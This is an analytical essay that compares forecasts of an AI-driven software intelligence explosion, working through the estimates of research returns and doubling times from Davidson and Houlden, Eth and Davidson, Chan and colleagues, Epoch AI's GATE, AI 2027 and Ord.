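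## What takeoff forecasts conclude under each measure

Forecasters divide different measures of output by different measures of input, so their values of r are hard to compare. The table uses the same two input growth rates throughout, with figures Tadepalli collects. The first, 0.86 log points a year, is the growth in staff at leading labs. The second, 1.15, also counts spending on experimental compute.

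| Output measure | Growth in log points a year | r, staff only (0.86) | r, staff and compute (1.15) | Above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, scale-independent part only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Neither |
| Training efficiency, computer vision | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.80 | Staff only |
| Training efficiency, language models | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.86 | Staff only |
| Running cost at a fixed score, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.02 | Both |
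| Raw price at a fixed score | 2.2 to 6.8 | 2.6 to 7.9 | 1.9 to 5.9 | Both |

The vision and language rows are comparable because both measure the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Their estimates differ by only 8%, and both fall below 1 when the input includes compute. The first row covers only one component of training efficiency, so it isn't an alternative estimate of the whole. The last row overstates software progress because prices also fall when chips get cheaper, sellers cut their margins or developers spend more on training to make models cheaper to run.

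The training rows have to be converted into copies with the exponent c before they can be compared with the adjusted running cost. If c is 2 for training efficiency, the 1.07 for vision becomes 2.1, which is higher than the 1.36 for running costs. If c is 1, the order in the table doesn't change.

The choice of workforce affects r more than the choice among these three rows. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Dividing by that rate gives an r of 4.4 for vision, 4.8 for language models and 5.7 for running costs. The sector-wide rate is the better choice if frontier labs depend heavily on ideas from elsewhere. Neither column holds compute fixed, and correcting the second column for that would put every row except the last below 1.

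### From efficiency to overall software quality

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), the Forethought report with the imaginary paper-writing AI, starts from published rates of efficiency improvement, which vary widely. Training efficiency doubled every 9 or 16 months in image recognition (depending on the study), every 4 to 6 months in machine translation, every 4 months in the board game Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota. With input growth of 0.86, the slowest of these rates would give an r of 0.6 and the fastest an r of almost 12.

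The estimates for translation and games came from rougher analyses of shorter periods, so Eth and Davidson put most weight on the estimate for language models. They then moved from training efficiency to a broader measure of software in two steps. The table shows how each step would change r, with the same two input growth rates as before.

| Measure of software | Doubling time | Log points a year | r with 0.86 | r with 1.15 |
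|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | 8 months | 1.04 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Compromise between training and running efficiency | 6 months | 1.39 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Capability gains included | 3 months | 2.77 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The first step uses a figure midway between 8 months for training and about 4 months for running costs. Eth and Davidson consider 8 months too slow because it leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, and 4 months too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and lower margins.

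Eth and Davidson also give a reason why running efficiency might improve more slowly than training efficiency. Suppose a new method lets a model half the size perform equally well. Running the model then takes half the compute, but training it takes only a quarter, because the smaller model also needs half as much data under the Chinchilla rule. If all progress were of this kind and training efficiency doubled every 8 months, running efficiency would double every 16 months, and r would be 0.6 instead of 1.2. They still expect the two to grow at similar rates, because other techniques, such as distillation, mainly reduce the compute needed to run a model.

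The second step adds new capabilities. Eth and Davidson count a capability gain as one doubling of software if it raises the total cognitive output of AI systems as much as doubling their efficiency would. They tentatively put the combined rate at four doublings a year. They don't just add the two kinds of progress, because a lab can use better training to make a model cheaper to run or more capable, but can't get the full benefit of both.

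This definition sets c to 1, but it moves the uncertainty about c into the growth rate of software, which nobody can measure directly in these units. Eth and Davidson concede that the unit is "murkier" before AI can do all AI research, and all the existing data come from that period. The second step's doubling of r therefore depends on a judgment about how much new capabilities are worth.

Tadepalli gives the resulting range for r as 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson use the example of λ = 1 and r = 3, where each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 30 days, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

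### How Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2

Davidson and Houlden use the same definition of software but set out their adjustments one by one. They start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and end with a slightly lower number, though one of their intermediate estimates is almost three times as high.

| Adjustment | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | – | 1.4 |
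| Better training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Scale of available hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row comes from the exponent c discussed earlier. The increase for post-training is a judgment. Fine-tuning and tools can greatly improve a model, but the gains may diminish quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

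Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter to account for experimental compute, which is less than the usual correction would require. They assume that labour accounts for half of research. If useful experimental compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, half of past progress would have come from compute, and r would have to fall by half. A reduction of a quarter implies that useful compute grew only a third as fast as the workforce. They argue that the most important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, which grew along with the labs' hardware, so a lab with far more compute could still run no more of these experiments than before. Halving r instead would have given a final value of about 0.8.

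Davidson and Houlden also adjust for hardware scale. Each time labs bought more hardware, researchers could look for algorithms that worked only at the new scale, and some improvements may have been easy to find. This source of progress would end if hardware were fixed. To estimate its size, Davidson and Houlden compare the 9-month doubling time for image recognition with OpenAI's 16 months, which tracks a single fixed score. They acknowledge that this isn't a true test of fixed hardware, since the compute needed for that score fell over time. The 9-month estimate also has an interval of 4 to 25 months, so the whole difference could be noise. Without this adjustment, the final r would be about 2.1.

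For the last step, they assume that software is ten orders of magnitude below its physical limit and that r falls linearly to zero as software approaches that limit. An improvement of three orders of magnitude by 2030 would lower r by about 0.5. They call the distance to the limit a massive remaining uncertainty.

Because so much of this is guesswork, they use a range for r from a third of the median to three times the median (0.4 to 3.6), with equal probability for equal ratios. About 58% of the probability is above r = 1, so they say progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate at first. The figure depends heavily on the median. If c were 1, the same method would give a range of 0.2 to 1.8 and a 27% chance of acceleration.

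### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after a lab automates all of its AI research. They imagine a system that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The simulation has three other main inputs:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes as soon as the lab deploys the system. They use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
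- The distance to the limits of software is 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.
- The parallel-labour exponent is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of AI labour doubles. It is λ multiplied by labour's share of research, and its median is 0.3.

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes mainly from surveys of researchers and simple calculations, which gave values between 5 and 28 for systems of about this ability. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

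In 57% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year. In 18%, at least ten years do. A "year of progress" means the amount that software and hardware together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement, or 24 doublings at their assumed rate of four a year.

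Twenty-four doublings are possible without an r above 1. With an eightfold initial speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days instead of three months. The table shows the results over the first year for several values of r, with the parallel-labour exponent at 0.3. It leaves out the limits on software and keeps r constant.

| r | Software doublings in the first year | Years of overall progress |
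|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 4.0 |
| 1.2 | No limit after 11 months | No limit |

Even at an r of 0.4, the bottom of the range, software alone would match today's overall pace for a year. At an r of 0.9, progress would slow throughout but still amount to three years' worth in one year. The initial speed-up matters at least as much as r here. With an r of 1, an initial speed-up of 2 instead of 8 would produce only one year of progress, while a speed-up of 32 would produce 16 years.

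An r of 1.2 implies unlimited progress only if r stays constant. In the full simulation, r falls as software improves. From a starting value of 1.2, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the first system and the limit, and progress then slows. Ten years of progress in one year therefore requires both a high r and a distant limit, which is why Davidson and Houlden consider it unlikely.

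The choice of output metric affects these two forecasts differently. Whether progress accelerates depends on how training efficiency is converted into copies, while the chance of three fast years depends largely on how much researchers think an automated workforce would help at first. That estimate doesn't require a value for r, but little data supports it.

### The tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues forecast a tenfold speed-up within about 1.5 years of full automation, at which point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They base this forecast on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields of AI research, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

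With the average exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so the tenfold rise takes about 17 months.

The same method works for other values of r. If the first doubling takes D months and each later doubling takes q times as long as the last, the pace is ten times as fast after

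0.9 × D/(1 − q) months, where q = 2^(−λ(1 − 1/r))

The next table holds D at 4.5 months and varies β to produce each value of r. It uses three values of λ: the average from Chan and colleagues, the standard case of 1, and the 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden use as their parallel-labour exponent.

| r | λ = 1.40 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never | Never | Never |
| 1.07 | 5.5 years | 7.6 years | 25 years |
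| 1.2 | 2.3 years | 3.1 years | 9.9 years |
| 1.39 (the average exponents) | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 6.0 years |
| 1.9 | 0.9 years | 1.2 years | 3.6 years |

The figure of "about 1.5 years" applies only to the middle of the range from 1.2 to 1.9. At 1.2, the same calculation gives 2.3 years. At 1.07, which is both Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency and the table's value for computer vision, it gives more than five years. A lab would almost certainly get more compute in that time, so the assumption of fixed hardware would no longer be realistic.

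At an r of 0.9, progress never becomes ten times as fast, but it doesn't stop. With λ at 1.40, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last. After 17 months, software would be about ten times as good as at the start, and the pace of progress would have fallen by 30%. With an r of 1.07, software would be about 18 times as good after 17 months, and the pace would have risen by 30%. With an r of 1.39, it would be several hundred times as good. A small error in r around the threshold therefore makes only a modest difference in the first year and a half.

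All of these results assume that r stays constant, that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, and that neither compute nor data holds research back. Chan and colleagues describe the second assumption as potentially questionable when A is training efficiency. They also point out that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, and the equations may not hold at the growth rates of an intelligence explosion.

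The calculation also mixes two measures of output. The exponents come from fields in which efficiency doubled every 8 to 11 months. The 4.5-month first doubling comes from work that combined many benchmarks into one capability index, which implied faster savings in training compute. If the first doubling took 8.4 months, as in the older data on language models, the tenfold speed-up would take about 2.7 years. Using the faster rate throughout would instead raise r, because output would have grown more for the same research input. Using the same measure for the exponents and the first doubling could therefore give a longer or shorter time, depending on the measure.

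A larger omission makes the forecast slower than it might be. The calculation starts from today's doubling time of 4.5 months, so it leaves out the immediate speed-up from replacing thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions. Davidson and Houlden estimate that speed-up at a factor of 8. With their median values and no limit on software, the pace of progress would pass ten times today's after about two months, even though their λ is much lower. Most of that increase would come from the first deployment rather than from the feedback loop.

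### Forecasts that use other outputs

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the effect of AI on the whole economy. Its measure of AI progress is effective compute, which rises when the world builds more chips, chips improve or better algorithms get more out of each chip. The model uses effective compute for training and running AI to calculate the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. These two outputs resemble Tadepalli's capability and efficiency, and Tadepalli's main estimate of how easily one research task can replace another comes from *GATE*.

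Users of *GATE* can set the returns to research themselves. As in other models of a whole economy, growth can accelerate even when software research alone could not sustain it, because output pays for more chips. Delays in building factories, limits on energy and tasks that AI can't yet do all slow growth. Epoch AI acknowledges that effective compute treats algorithmic progress as one-dimensional and ignores that an algorithm may save more compute at one scale than at another. A user who enters returns estimated from training efficiency therefore also imports that measure's problems.

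For its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project relied less on r, according to Davidson and Houlden, and more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without help from AI. Research output is then a list of abilities, such as matching the best human coders or far surpassing the best human researchers. If people would need six years to get from one milestone to the next and AI makes research nine times as fast on average, the step takes eight months.

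A forecast based on how long people would take to do the research doesn't need a unit of software, so rescaling an index can't change the result, though the time estimate still has to account for ideas getting harder to find. However, forecasters have to guess the length of research projects that nobody has done and the speed-up at each milestone. The guessed speed-ups ranged from 5 for a system that surpasses human coders to 417 for one that surpasses human researchers.

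The median forecast in *AI 2027* was eight months from the coding milestone to an AI researcher far better than any human. To compare this with their own results, Davidson and Houlden converted it to effective compute. They judged the step to be worth a millionfold increase, or about six years of progress at recent rates. By that rough conversion, their model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median. Much of the disagreement could come from the conversion, which depends on how much effective compute it takes to move from an average expert to an exceptional one.

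Ord asks how long each cycle of improvement takes, rather than estimating r for AI. If the first cycle lasts 12 months and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into two years, and A would become infinite even if each cycle added only one point. If instead the nth cycle takes 12/n months, so that the first four last 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, the total length has no upper limit, and A stays finite at every date, however much each cycle adds. Cycle length is measured in months, so this test works for any output metric that would have to rise without limit.

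The test determines only whether growth could approach a vertical asymptote. Ord thinks cycles would more likely shorten until they reached some minimum length. Progress would accelerate as they shortened, then continue at a high but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as AI approached a limit. A forecaster who correctly measured r above 1 early in this sequence could still be wrong about later progress.

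Davidson and Houlden checked whether the time needed to retrain models would change their results. They assumed that training runs must halve in length each time the pace of progress doubles, and that the lab gives up some of its software gains to shorten them. This changed the estimated chance of three years of progress in one year by only about a percentage point. But they set no minimum length for a training run, so a tenfold speed-up would shorten a three-month run to nine days.

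A minimum time per model generation would not necessarily rule out the main forecast. If each generation took a month, 24 doublings in a year would require each one to be four times as good as the last. If each took three months, it would have to be 64 times as good.
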